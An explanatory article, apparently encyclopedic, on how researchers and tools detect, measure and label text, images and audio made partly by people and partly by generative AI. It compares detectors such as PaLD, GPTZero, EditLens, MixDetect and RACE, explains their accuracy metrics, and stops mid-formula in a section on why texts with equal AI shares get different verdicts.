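# Detecting and labelling content made partly by people and partly by AI

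## What makes a work partly synthetic?

A partly synthetic work is a text, picture or recording in which generative AI made or altered some of the content, and the rest came from a person, a camera, a microphone or an instrument. Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or sound, usually in answer to a written instruction (a prompt). Most methods for recognising and labelling its output were developed for the simpler case of works made entirely by a person or entirely by AI.

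Many works are now made partly by people and partly by AI. A student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve the English, and the chatbot keeps the argument but rewords most of the sentences. A photographer erases a passer-by from a street scene, and an AI model generates the part of the wall that the passer-by had hidden. A songwriter records a guitar part, then uses a program to sing her lyric in a generated voice.

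The photographer used inpainting, in which the user marks a region and adds a prompt, and a generative model fills the region with synthesised content (*Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics*, 2025). A music recording is made of separate layers called stems, and in the song the vocal stem is synthetic but the guitar stem is not.

### How common mixed work is

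Nobody has a count of partly synthetic works. The nearest evidence is what people ask chatbots to do. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of conversations (1.5 million, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*). Writing was one of three topics that together made up nearly 80% of the total. About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise modify text the user supplied (quoted in Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025, *EditLens*). That figure counts requests, so it somewhat overstates the number of mixed works, because a critique may leave the text unchanged and users can discard an edit.

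The two-thirds figure dates from 2025, and use has grown since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports more than 1 billion users and still lists writing among the leading uses. Multimedia, which covers making, analysing and finding images and other media, had reached 7.8% of messages and was growing fastest.

Experiments that log whole writing sessions suggest that the same person often asks for both edits and finished text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 100 people wrote short stories with access to an AI tool. Of their 357 requests, 38% were for edits and 30% for full stories, yet 91% of the writers asked for at least one complete draft. People also differ in how much they rely on AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people a chatbot while they wrote an essay on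 money and happiness. About half used it lightly or not at all, including 12 who refused to let it generate any of the essay, and the rest relied on it heavily.

### Interleaved and entangled mixes

If a student writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, the mix is interleaved, and each word has one author. If the chatbot instead paraphrases the student's paragraph, the mix is entangled, and every sentence combines both contributions. Thai and colleagues, who drew this distinction for text, call interleaved mixes heterogeneous and entangled mixes homogeneous.

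The question "Which words are the AI's?" has a correct answer for an interleaved text, even if only the writer knows it, but often has none for an entangled text. Suppose the student wrote "The plan failed because nobody paid for it" and the chatbot rewrote it as "The initiative collapsed for want of funding". Nearly all the words are now the chatbot's, but the claim is still entirely the student's, so labelling the sentence as either AI or human would leave out one of the contributors.

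In real co-writing, authorship also changes much more often than once per paragraph. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write in an editor that logged every insertion and deletion by the person and by the AI. They used the logs to label each token (a word or piece of a word) as human, AI, or mixed, as when AI corrects a human word. The 362 texts they kept, which they named the AITDNA dataset, averaged 459 words. AI supplied 51% of the tokens, and authorship switched about 23 times per text, or roughly once every twenty words. An older dataset for finding the boundaries between human and AI passages averages fewer than three switches per text.

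The erased passer-by looks like a clean case of interleaving, since the photographer marked out the region. It is less clean in the pixels. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, compared edited photographs with their originals and found many pixels inside the marked region that the model had left alone, along with changes outside it, such as altered lighting and colours that bled across the edge. Their remedy is to measure the difference at each pixel,

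D(x, y) = |original(x, y) − edited(x, y)|,

and to count a pixel as altered when D exceeds a threshold τ. A low τ picks up faint changes and a high τ only strong ones. So even here "how much of this photograph is AI?" has an answer only after someone has chosen τ, and only for someone who holds the original.

The song is both interleaved and entangled. An engineer can separate the guitar from the voice, but the voice itself combines the songwriter's words with sound generated by AI.

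### Four quantities that come apart

People who argue about how much AI is in a work may have any of four things in mind.

The AI share is the proportion of words, pixels or seconds that AI made or altered. Edit magnitude is how much AI changed a human original, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete replacement. For text, researchers commonly compute it as one minus a similarity score between the original and the edited version. Edit magnitude has no obvious value for the generated voice, because there was no earlier human performance to compare it with, but the AI share of the vocal stem is 100%.

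Human creative contribution is what a person decided or expressed, such as the lyric, the argument or the framing of the shot. There is no formula for it, and it can be large even when the AI share is 100%, as in that same vocal stem. The last quantity is the effect on the audience, meaning whether the change alters what a reader, viewer or listener would believe.

Suppose a 12-megapixel news photograph shows a man holding a pistol that covers 60,000 pixels. If someone erases the pistol by inpainting, the AI share is 0.5%, the edit magnitude is close to zero, and the photographer's contribution is all still there, but the picture now shows an unarmed man. By contrast, running an AI noise filter over the whole frame could push the AI share towards 100% without changing what viewers believe.

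In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a protester in Minnesota, in which she appeared to be sobbing. Half an hour earlier, the Homeland Security secretary had posted a version in which her expression was neutral. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* found that the two images otherwise appeared to be the same. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought AI had probably made the change.

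Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, argue that for edits of this kind, where the edit is made matters more than how much is changed. To find the places that matter, their software covers one part of an image at a time, has a captioning model describe the rest, and checks whether the description of the main subject changes. The model's description is only a stand-in for what a person would believe, but it gives a rough measure of the fourth quantity.

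A small AI edit can also change the meaning of a text. Abdulhai and colleagues asked chatbots to revise student essays from 2021, in one condition by fixing only the grammar. One student had written of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's judgement.

### Four tools

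A detector is software that judges from the content alone whether AI was involved. Text detectors typically use how predictable each word is to a language model, or are trained on examples to recognize AI prose. Image detectors check for signs of AI in the noise, texture and edges. The output is usually a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. A detector has no access to the earlier version of an edited work. *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (2026) points out that once someone has edited an image, no analysis of the finished pixels can recover what it used to show. A detector could at best report that a patch of wall is synthetic, not that a person had been standing in front of it.

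A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator places in its output and that a detector with the right key or model can read later. After immigration officers shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an image spread that appeared to show him holding a gun, though video showed a phone. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, checked the image with Google's Gemini and found SynthID, the watermark for images that Google's tool has created or edited. The watermark links the image to the tool but doesn't show how much of the picture the tool made. Briceño suggests that someone may only have asked for a sharper version of a video still.

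A provenance record is signed metadata attached to a file that lists how the file was made, such as which camera took a photo, which program cropped it and which AI tool filled in a region. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signature lets anyone check whether the record has changed since the tool wrote it. A reader sees only the recorded history, not evidence in the picture itself, so the method depends on every tool adding to the record and on the metadata staying attached. For example, if someone copies an essay and pastes it as plain text, the copy won't have the metadata.

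A disclosure label is a notice to the audience that AI played a part, such as a caption, a credit or a badge on a post. In the simplest case, it depends on somebody knowing about the AI and choosing to mention it, and either condition can fail. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reported that the White House posted the Armstrong picture without disclosing the change. Senator Dick Durbin's office showed an AI-enhanced image of the Pretti scene on the Senate floor. A spokesperson told AFP, in a story on SpaceDaily, that staff had not realised the image "had been slightly edited".

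### What counts as "AI-generated" text

Testing a detector requires comparing its output with the correct answer, but researchers disagree about what the correct answer is for mixed text. Dycke and colleagues found five definitions of AI-generated text in the literature and added two more, one content-based and one author-based.

| Definition | What receives a label | When the label is "AI" |
|---|---|---|
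| Document-level | The whole text | AI wrote at least a set share of the tokens |
| Sentence-level | Each sentence | AI wrote at least a set share of that sentence |
| Boundary-level | Passages between a fixed number of switches | The best-fitting division gives the passage to AI |
| Intent-based | Each sentence | AI wrote it, and the prompt broke a rule (say, it asked for more than polishing) |
| Content-based | Each sentence | AI wrote it, and its content broke a rule (say, it supplies a key argument) |
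| Membership-based | Runs of words | The phrases do not occur in a reference collection of human writing |
| Author-based | Runs of words | The phrases do not occur in the same author's other writing |

The same text can be labelled AI under one row and human under the next. Its label can also change within a row, depending on the threshold. The document-level rule divides the number of AI tokens by the total number of tokens and compares the result with a threshold, again written τ. An essay of 400 tokens, 160 of them from a chatbot, has an AI share of 0.4, so it is labelled human if τ is 0.5 and AI if τ is 0.25. Tokens of mixed origin do not count towards the share, which makes the formula a poor fit for entangled writing.

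Older test collections rarely state how much AI involvement a document needs to be labelled "AI". In two that Dycke and colleagues examined, Mixset and a portion of DetectRL, every document is labelled "AI", including some whose AI share is zero. Headline figures can also be loosely defined. Abdulhai and colleagues describe 21% of the peer reviews at a 2026 machine-learning conference as "AI-generated" in their summary, but later as "generated or heavily edited" by AI. Laws also set their own definitions.

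### Reading an accuracy figure

The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly flags. If the rate is 2% and a university checks 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, the detector will wrongly flag about 20 of them.

F1 combines two other numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are AI, recall is the share of AI items that the detector catches, and

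F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

AUC (some papers write AUROC) measures a detector's performance across all thresholds rather than at just one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

F1 alone can be badly misleading, as the AITDNA results show. With τ at 0.5, a program that labelled every text AI would score an F1 of 0.743, because most of the texts are mostly AI. ADAL, a freely available detector, scored exactly that, with a false positive rate of 100% and an AUC of 0.235, far worse than guessing. Log Rank, a method based on how highly a language model ranks each word among its own predictions, had almost the same F1. It flagged 98.6% of the human texts because its threshold was set in the wrong place, but its AUC of 0.825 shows that its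 scores separated human from AI texts fairly well.

The commercial detectors did much better. GPTZero reached an F1 of 0.908 with an 11.5% false positive rate, and Pangram reached 0.932 with 15.5%. However, a text that was 40% AI counted as human in this test, and Dycke and colleagues treated a verdict of "mixed" as "AI", so some of the false positives may be correct detections of AI writing.

Under the intent-based definition, which allows polishing and forbids everything else, GPTZero's F1 fell to 0.255 and Pangram's to 0.250, below all eight open detectors. Many university rules make roughly the same distinction. Whether a sentence is permitted then depends on the prompt behind it, which a detector does not receive.

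## How do detectors find the AI's part in a co-written text?

A detector that has only the finished text might estimate how much of it AI wrote, mark the sentences AI wrote, or estimate how heavily AI rewrote a human draft. Detection is easiest when each sentence was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI.

### Interleaved text

A detector trained only on wholly human and wholly AI texts gives inconsistent results on mixed texts. In *PALD*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025) had an AI model overwrite two human texts bit by bit and ran a standard detector at each stage. The detector still labelled one text as human when AI had written three quarters of it, but labelled the other text as AI when AI had written only a quarter.

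Their own system, PaLD (Partial-LLM Detector, where an LLM is a large language model of the kind behind chatbots), reuses the score underneath such verdicts. As the AI share rises, that score tends to drift from its typical human value to its typical AI value. To measure the drift, the researchers took human stories and business reviews, blanked out random sentences and had the model GPT-4o fill the gaps. This gave them thousands of texts with a known AI share, and they recorded how the scores were spread at each share from 10% to 90%. For a new text with score t, Bayes' rule turns the relationship round:

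P(share | t) ∝ P(t | share) × P(share).

An AI-written share is probable if texts with that share often get the score t. PaLD reports the most probable share and a range around it. It measures the share in characters because sentences differ in length. In one of the paper's examples, AI wrote two of the four sentences but 109 of the 197 characters, or 55%.

On test texts with shares of about 25%, 50% and 75%, the estimates were off by an average of 12 percentage points for stories and 14 for reviews. For stories, ranges that contained the true share 84% of the time were about 39 points wide, so a typical result might be "between 30% and 69%".

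Finding the sentences takes a different trick, since one sentence on its own gives a detector very little to work with. PaLD stitches sentences together. It takes a set of sentences S, joins them into one text, joins all the remaining sentences into another, and subtracts the scores:

f(S) = T(sentences in S) − T(all other sentences),

where T is the detector's score and a higher score means more AI-like. If S contains exactly the AI's sentences, one text is all AI and the other all human, so the difference should be at its largest. If S is partly wrong, both texts are mixtures and the difference shrinks. PaLD tries every set and keeps the one with the largest difference. A ten-sentence text has 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 sets, which takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and each extra sentence doubles the number. A shortcut that adds one sentence at a time needs about two seconds but gets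 fewer sentences right (74% instead of 83% on stories).

The "− 2" excludes the sets "every sentence" and "no sentence", so PaLD always marks at least one sentence as AI but never all of them. The search therefore makes sense only for a text already known to be mixed.

PaLD's full search labelled 83% of story sentences and 80% of review sentences correctly, compared with 65% and 62% for the best detector that scored sentences one at a time. But PaLD still got at least one sentence wrong in about three quarters of the texts.

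Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar material. With a detector trained on stories, PaLD labelled 72% of sentences correctly in scientific abstracts and 62% in Wikipedia articles. On texts finished by GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, it did about as well as chance. The method assumes that each sentence has one author, which cannot hold for many of the AITDNA texts because authorship switched so often.

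### GPTZero's "mixed" class

GPTZero, one of the commercial detectors in the AITDNA test, classifies a document as human, AI or mixed. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, give a good reason for the mixed class in *GPTZero*. If a detector with only two classes returns "50% AI", the result could mean that half the document is AI-written, or that there is a 50% chance all of it is. A mixed class lets the service report its confidence separately from the amount of AI text.

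Users can still easily misread the result. The percentage on the screen is the model's confidence. GPTZero tells its users that "100% AI" means the model is confident that AI wrote the document as a whole, not that AI wrote 100% of the sentences. For a mixed document, the result also gives the number of sentences that AI probably wrote. The same network produces the verdict and the sentence scores, but it scores each sentence only on a scale from human to AI. Adam and colleagues had no well-defined criterion for a mixed sentence.

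Definitions of mixed text have also varied. Adam and colleagues define a "polished" text as a human document that an AI model improved in response to one prompt, and they classify it as AI. GPTZero's help page *What do AI subclass categories mean?* instead lists polished text as mixed, along with "concatenated" text, where human and AI passages appear in the same document.

GPTZero correctly classified 4,175 of 4,631 AI-polished texts (90%) as polished, but misclassified 247 as AI-written and 205 as human-written. These were the company's own data, and its definition of polishing excludes texts that AI barely changed or changed almost beyond recognition. The excluded texts are probably the hardest to classify, since the polished texts misclassified as AI-written differed more from their originals, on average, than those misclassified as human-written. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational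 Content* (2025) reports far worse results from an outside test of an older version, in which GPTZero labelled 56 purely AI-written texts about cybersecurity as mixed and only 3 as AI.

### Entangled text: EditLens

A polished essay is an entangled mix, so asking which sentences are the AI's gets nowhere. EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built for such texts, gives the whole text one score for edit magnitude. They trained it in five steps:

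1. They collected human reviews, stories, news reports and educational web pages from before the spread of chatbots in 2022.
2. They had three AI models edit these texts, using a list of 303 prompts such as "Make this more descriptive", and also had AI write a new text to match each original.
3. They measured the distance between each original and its edited version.
4. They converted the distance to a target between 0 and 1.
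5. They trained a language model to predict the target from the edited version alone.

For step 3 they tried two measures. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The other, soft n-grams, is the fraction of phrases in the edited text, within a certain range of lengths, that have a close equivalent in the original. A higher fraction means a lighter edit. If an AI deletes half an essay and leaves the rest alone, the essay scores as unedited, because this measure counts only phrases in the edited version.

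Step 4 needs two cut-offs. For embeddings, Thai and colleagues treat a distance of up to 0.03 as too slight to matter (a corrected typo, say) and set the target to 0. From 0.15 upwards, about where text written from scratch by AI begins, the target is 1. In between it rises in a straight line,

target = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03),

so a distance of 0.09 gives 0.5.

To test whether the distances match what people notice, three readers with long exposure to AI prose looked at 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and picked the more heavily edited version. Agreement among the readers and the embedding measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves plenty of disagreement.

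It may seem odd that a model can estimate the distance to a draft it has never received. In effect it learns an average. The best possible prediction for an edited text y is

E[distance | y],

the average edit magnitude over all the texts that read exactly like y. Suppose two students hand in the same paragraph, one after a light edit of a good draft and the other after a complete rewrite of a poor one. EditLens must give both the same score.

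Even so, EditLens separates human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts well. On a test with all three classes, its macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores) was 90.4, and GPTZero's was 72.7. Most of the difference came from edited text, where EditLens scored 86.8 and GPTZero 50.9. The two were much closer on generated text, at 94.1 and 89.8.

Some of that gap may come from definitions. Thai and colleagues took the most probable of GPTZero's three verdicts and counted "AI" as an error on an edited text, though that verdict would be correct for a version that classes polished text as AI. They also tuned EditLens's cut-offs on texts from the same collection as the test. Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector that competes with GPTZero. But the team released the data and models, and other groups have since run them.

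EditLens's performance dropped less than PaLD's on unfamiliar material. Its macro-F1 fell from 90.4 to 86.6 on emails from the company Enron, a kind of writing absent from its training data, and to 85.0 on texts from Llama 3.3, an AI model also absent from that data.

People also revise text that AI wrote. Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on a collection of AI output that human experts had revised. The score fell in 89% of the documents, by 0.33 on average. A single AI edit of a human text raised the score by 0.38, while an AI edit of an AI text hardly changed it (−0.05). So the score responds to AI involvement and not simply to change. But a mid-range score could mean either that AI touched up a human draft or that a person revised an AI draft, and a university may want to treat those very differently.

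### Scope and intensity: MixDetect

One score per text also leaves out how the editing is spread. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, split the overall edit magnitude S into scope Q, the proportion of words that AI affected, and intensity M, the average size of the change to those words:

S = Q × M.

If a chatbot lightly adjusts 400 words of a 500-word essay (Q = 0.8, M = 0.2), S is 0.16. S is also 0.16 if the chatbot leaves 400 words alone and replaces the other 100 almost entirely (Q = 0.2, M = 0.8). A teacher might be happy with light proofreading throughout but object to a conclusion that the chatbot wrote.

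Bao and colleagues label individual words by aligning each edited text with its original. Runs of identical words serve as anchors. Between the anchors, an algorithm pairs up words with similar meanings in context, without changing their order. A word kept from the original counts as unedited. A substituted word counts as edited, with an intensity of 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets the maximum intensity of 1.

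For example, suppose AI changes "The plan failed because nobody paid for it" to "The plan collapsed because nobody ever paid for it". Seven of the nine words in the new sentence are unchanged, "ever" is an insertion, and "collapsed" replaces "failed". If the similarity of "collapsed" and "failed" is 0.7, the intensity of the substitution is 0.3. Then Q = 2/9 = 0.22, M = (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and S = 0.14. Words that AI deleted get no label because they aren't in the new text.

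The trained model receives only the edited text and predicts, for each word, the probability that AI edited it and the intensity of any edit. MixDetect estimates which words differ from the draft, which has a definite answer once the rules for aligning the two texts are fixed. It therefore avoids the unanswerable question of whose words an entangled text contains.

On the EditLens test texts, the detector separated edited from unedited words with an AUC of 0.885. It was much worse at judging how large a change was. For substituted words, the correlation between predicted and actual intensity was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. Over whole texts, the correlation was 0.88 for scope and 0.64 for intensity.

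Measuring scope and intensity separately helps show how different requests to AI affect a text. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, built a collection of human texts that AI models had polished to varying degrees. When Bao and colleagues ran MixDetect on it, heavier requests mainly increased scope, while intensity stayed fairly steady. They also ran it on edits by the writing assistant Grammarly, where "Make it more detailed" was among the commands that raised scope most and "Paraphrase it" had a relatively large effect on intensity.

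A more important check is whether MixDetect reacts to human revision as well as AI editing. Bao and colleagues took 86 human essays that their writers had revised themselves, and compared them with AI-edited versions of the same essays. The average S was 0.011 both before and after the human revision, and 0.594 after AI editing. In a collection of AI texts that professional writers had reworked, S fell in 97% of cases, and it fell about three times as much in the passages the writers had changed as in the rest. In another set of AI texts revised by people, however, S fell in only two thirds of cases.

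For sorting texts into the three classes, Bao and colleagues trained a version of MixDetect that also learned from fully generated text. Its macro-F1 was 91.6, against 88.1 for a public EditLens model. The difference was largest on the Enron emails, where MixDetect scored 86.5 and the EditLens model 67.4. Thai and colleagues reported a far smaller drop for EditLens on emails, probably because their main results came from a 24-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than the public one. Compared with the large model's published scores, MixDetect is about one point better on familiar material and no better on emails, so its main contribution is the word-level detail. Bao and colleagues warn against using it as the sole basis for a finding of academic misconduct.

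### Editing is not weak generation

EditLens and MixDetect both measure editing on a scale with fully generated text at the top, which treats generation as the extreme case of editing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) at Boston University tested that idea in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They took 1,000 human texts from Wikipedia, the instruction site WikiHow, research abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Three AI models edited each text with 31 prompts at three strengths, which left 273,420 edited texts for analysis. Eight models also wrote about 40,000 texts from scratch. For every text, the researchers computed 14 simple features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and reading difficulty.

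Two features distinguished generated text from human text most reliably across models and kinds of writing. Lexical diversity, the variety of the vocabulary, was about two standard deviations higher in generated text. Entropy, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often, was about one standard deviation higher.

Editing raised diversity slightly and lowered entropy slightly compared with the human originals. A weaker form of generation would have raised both, by less than full generation does. The big change was a drop in lexical density, the share of content words such as nouns and verbs rather than words like "the" and "of". The average drop was three times the standard deviation of the changes, yet lexical density is of little help in recognising generated text.

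Shan and colleagues then compared a simple classifier based on the 14 features with a version of EditLens. The figures are AUCs.

| Method | Human or generated? | Edited or generated? | Human or edited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 style features | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average of both scores | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Edited text is close to human writing and far from generated text on the 14 style features. EditLens detects signs of editing that these features miss, but it is less reliable at telling edited text from generated text. A university that bans all AI use needs to tell edited text from human writing (last column), and EditLens does this better alone than in combination with the style features. A university that allows polishing but bans generated essays needs to tell edited text from generated text (middle column), and the simple style features do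 this better than EditLens, a trained language model.

The style pattern may not last, however. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the three editing models, raised entropy, while the other two lowered it. The features also distinguished its generated texts from human ones with only 79% accuracy, compared with more than 92% for each of the other seven models. In a smaller test with newer commercial models, accuracy was 82% for Gemini-3-Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini. All the texts were in English, and the editing experiment included no commercial models.

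### Creator and editor as separate roles

A "mixed" class groups human essays polished by AI with AI essays disguised as human writing ("humanising"), although many rules allow polishing and forbid disguise. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every text a creator, who supplies the content and argument, and an editor, who settles the wording.

| | Human editor | AI editor |
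|---|---|---|
| **Human creator** | Human-written | AI-polished |
| **AI creator** | Humanised | AI-generated |

RACE, a detector by Li and colleagues, tries to identify a text's creator from how its argument is structured. It uses Rhetorical Structure Theory, a method from the 1980s that represents a text as a tree of clauses with a named relation at each join. In "Critics say the plan failed because nobody paid for it", Attribution links "Critics say" to the rest, and Cause links the failure to the lack of money. Li and colleagues found that human creators use relatively more Attribution and Temporal relations (who said it, and when things happened), while AI creators use more Elaboration and Cause.

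These habits partly survive editing. Measured by how often they use each relation, human originals have an average similarity of 0.92 to their AI-polished versions and 0.84 to AI-generated texts. AI-generated texts have a similarity of 0.95 to their humanised versions. These differences are modest, so RACE combines the relations with the wording of each clause, where the editor's influence should show. It passes information about the wording up the tree to the root, using a different learned rule for each relation. A classifier then uses the result to assign one of the four classes.

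Li and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that only 1% of texts from other classes would wrongly receive its label. At those thresholds, RACE recognised 99% of human texts, 84% of polished ones, 74% of generated ones and 75% of humanised ones. Its average was 83%, compared with 80% for the best of twelve other methods. When the researchers removed the names of the relations, the figure for generated text dropped to 65%, which supports the idea that the structure of an argument can help identify its creator.

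The 83% is probably too high, because versions of the same text could appear in both the training and the test data. When Li and colleagues left a whole kind of writing out of training, the average fell to 76% for research papers, 60% for essays, 44% for news and 31% for creative writing. At 60%, RACE would miss two in five of the essays a university wants to check. Li and colleagues advise checking its output manually before acting on it.

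Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, also use four classes, but base them on how much the AI was asked to do: human, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI. For "low", the AI reworded a human text sentence by sentence and kept the order and the facts. For "high", it could restructure the whole piece. For "fully AI", it received only a short opening and wrote the rest. The label depends on the instruction, whereas EditLens's target depends on how far the result is from the draft. A text in which the AI reworded every sentence could therefore score high on EditLens and still count as "low" here.

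They applied the scheme to 600 BBC articles, 599 five-sentence stories and 204 introductions to computer-science papers, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the AI writers. Their classifier correctly classified 98% of the news texts and 97% of the stories in the GPT-4o set, but only 73% of the introductions, compared with 93% of the introductions in the Claude set. Paraphrasing the AI-involved texts with another program lowered accuracy sharply, unless the training data included paraphrased examples.

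The high figures come from a narrow test. Each AI class uses one style of prompt per kind of writing, so the classifier only has to distinguish a few types of instruction, while EditLens was trained on hundreds. None of the prompts covers what a student produces by pasting in a paragraph, accepting half the changes and then asking for another round. Zhao and colleagues leave that kind of writing to future work.

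## Is a text easier to detect when more of it is AI-written?

A text is usually easier to detect when more of it is AI-written, but detection often doesn't improve steadily. As AI edits more of a document, a detector's chance of flagging it can rise, fall and rise again, and some detectors do worse as the AI's share grows. The kind of editing can matter as much as the amount.

### Nine versions of the same document

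Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*. They collected 15,722 human-written documents, roughly 4,000 each of student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts, and had AI models edit them in eight successive rounds. The resulting benchmark, OpAI-Bench, contains nearly 280,000 versions in which the proportion of AI-edited sentences rises from 0% to 100%.

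| Version | AI-edited sentences | What the AI does in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Nothing |
| 1 | 15% | Polishes |
| 2 | 25% | Paraphrases |
| 3 | 40% | Changes the style |
| 4 | 50% | Compresses |
| 5 | 60% | Expands |
| 6 | 75% | Changes the style |
| 7 | 90% | Paraphrases |
| 8 | 100% | Polishes |

For example, a program puts the sentences of a 20-sentence essay in random order once and uses that order in every round. In round 1, the AI polishes the first three sentences in that order. In round 2, it paraphrases those three and two new ones. In round 4, it shortens ten sentences, three of which it has already edited three times. A sentence counts as AI-edited once the program selects it, even if the AI changes only a comma.

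For detectors that judge whole documents, the correct answer is "human" for the original and "AI" for all eight later versions. The published accuracy figures therefore show how often each detector flagged each version. These are the results for two well-known research detectors on two kinds of writing:

| AI-edited sentences | RADAR, essays | RADAR, news | Fast-DetectGPT, essays | Fast-DetectGPT, news |
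|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.8% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 47.7% |
| 15% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 19.7% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 36.2% | 0.3% | 11.1% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 0.6% | 10.1% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 42.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 22.2% |
| 60% | 49.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% | 22.4% |
| 75% | 53.1% | 1.0% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 52.5% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 18.2% |
| 100% | 55.8% | 2.0% | 12.1% | 23.9% |

RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program. On essays it comes fairly close to the expected pattern, but it also flags 29% of the untouched originals. On news, reports and abstracts it flags almost nothing, even when AI has edited every sentence.

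Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a language model assigns the words of a text a higher probability than the alternatives, as it tends to do with AI writing. In most cases, it flags texts less often as the AI editing proceeds. Bsharat and colleagues say it detects early edits in reports and news, but the first row of the table makes that doubtful, because it flagged 48.5% of the lightly edited news articles and 47.7% of the unedited ones. It was twice as likely to flag an unedited article as a fully edited one.

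### The dip at 50%

Many of the detectors do worse at version 4, where AI has edited half the sentences. The dip is clearest when detectors must identify which sentences AI edited, a task on which chatbots were also tested. On essays, the F1 of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 22.0 at version 1 to 65.5 at version 3, fell to 52.7 at version 4 and recovered to 69.7 at version 5. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 71.5 to 53.6 and recovered only to 57.9 when AI had edited everything. F1 tends to rise as AI sentences become more common, even if the detector is no better at recognising them, so a fall as the share of AI-edited sentences goes from 40% to 50% needs an explanation.

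Version 4 may be the hardest to detect because it is an even mixture of human and AI writing, or because it is the only version that the AI has just compressed. Bsharat and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing one thing at a time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor.

The researchers first kept the kind of edit fixed and varied the percentage of edited sentences. Detection did not generally collapse at 50%, and compression was usually harder to detect than paraphrase or expansion at a similar percentage. They then fixed the percentage at 25%, 50% or 75% and varied the kind of edit. For the chatbots, compressed text was generally the hardest to detect and expanded text the easiest, especially at the higher percentages. The detectors that judge whole documents showed a similar but less regular pattern. Finally, the researchers made each version directly from the human original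 instead of re-editing the previous version. The dip at version 4 shrank but remained, which suggests that much of it comes from compression and that repeated editing makes it worse.

A plausible reason for this is that an AI compressing a sentence mostly deletes words, so many of those left are still the person's, while an AI expanding a sentence adds words of its own. Two documents in which 50% of the sentences are AI-edited can therefore differ a good deal in how many words the AI chose.

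### Would better detectors show the same pattern?

OpAI-Bench has a large gap because it did not include Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, the products that universities are most likely to encounter, or EditLens, which was trained on edited text. Its eight document-level detectors were all openly available models or research tools, and one was trained on GPT-2 output. The researchers also kept each detector's default threshold. Sentence-level detectors that they retrained on OpAI-Bench were generally more stable, though results still varied with the kind of writing and the AI model used for editing.

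EditLens follows the amount of editing much more closely. Shan and colleagues sorted their AI-edited texts by edit ratio, which is the number of word changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. They ran a small version of EditLens with a threshold tuned to separate human from fully generated text. It flagged 15% of the texts with an edit ratio of up to 20%, then 64%, 86% and 94% in the next three bands, and 92% of the texts with a ratio above 80%. Shan and colleagues' own style-based classifier flagged far fewer, peaking at 32% and dropping to 27% in the top band.

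So the uneven pattern is partly a weakness of particular detectors. The two tests also measure different things, since OpAI-Bench counts the sentences that AI has touched and the edit ratio counts the words that changed. A detector that has only the finished text is more likely to respond to the number of changed words.

### Why equal shares get different verdicts

Even where the average score rises smoothly, individual texts differ in when the verdict changes. Lei and colleagues had an AI overwrite two texts, and the verdict changed at about 75% AI for one and about 25% for the other.

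A simplified model shows how that can happen. Suppose a text's score is h when a person has written all of it and a when AI has written all of it, and that the score moves in a straight line between them. If the detector says "AI" above a threshold γ, the verdict changes at

AI share = (γ − h) / (a − h).

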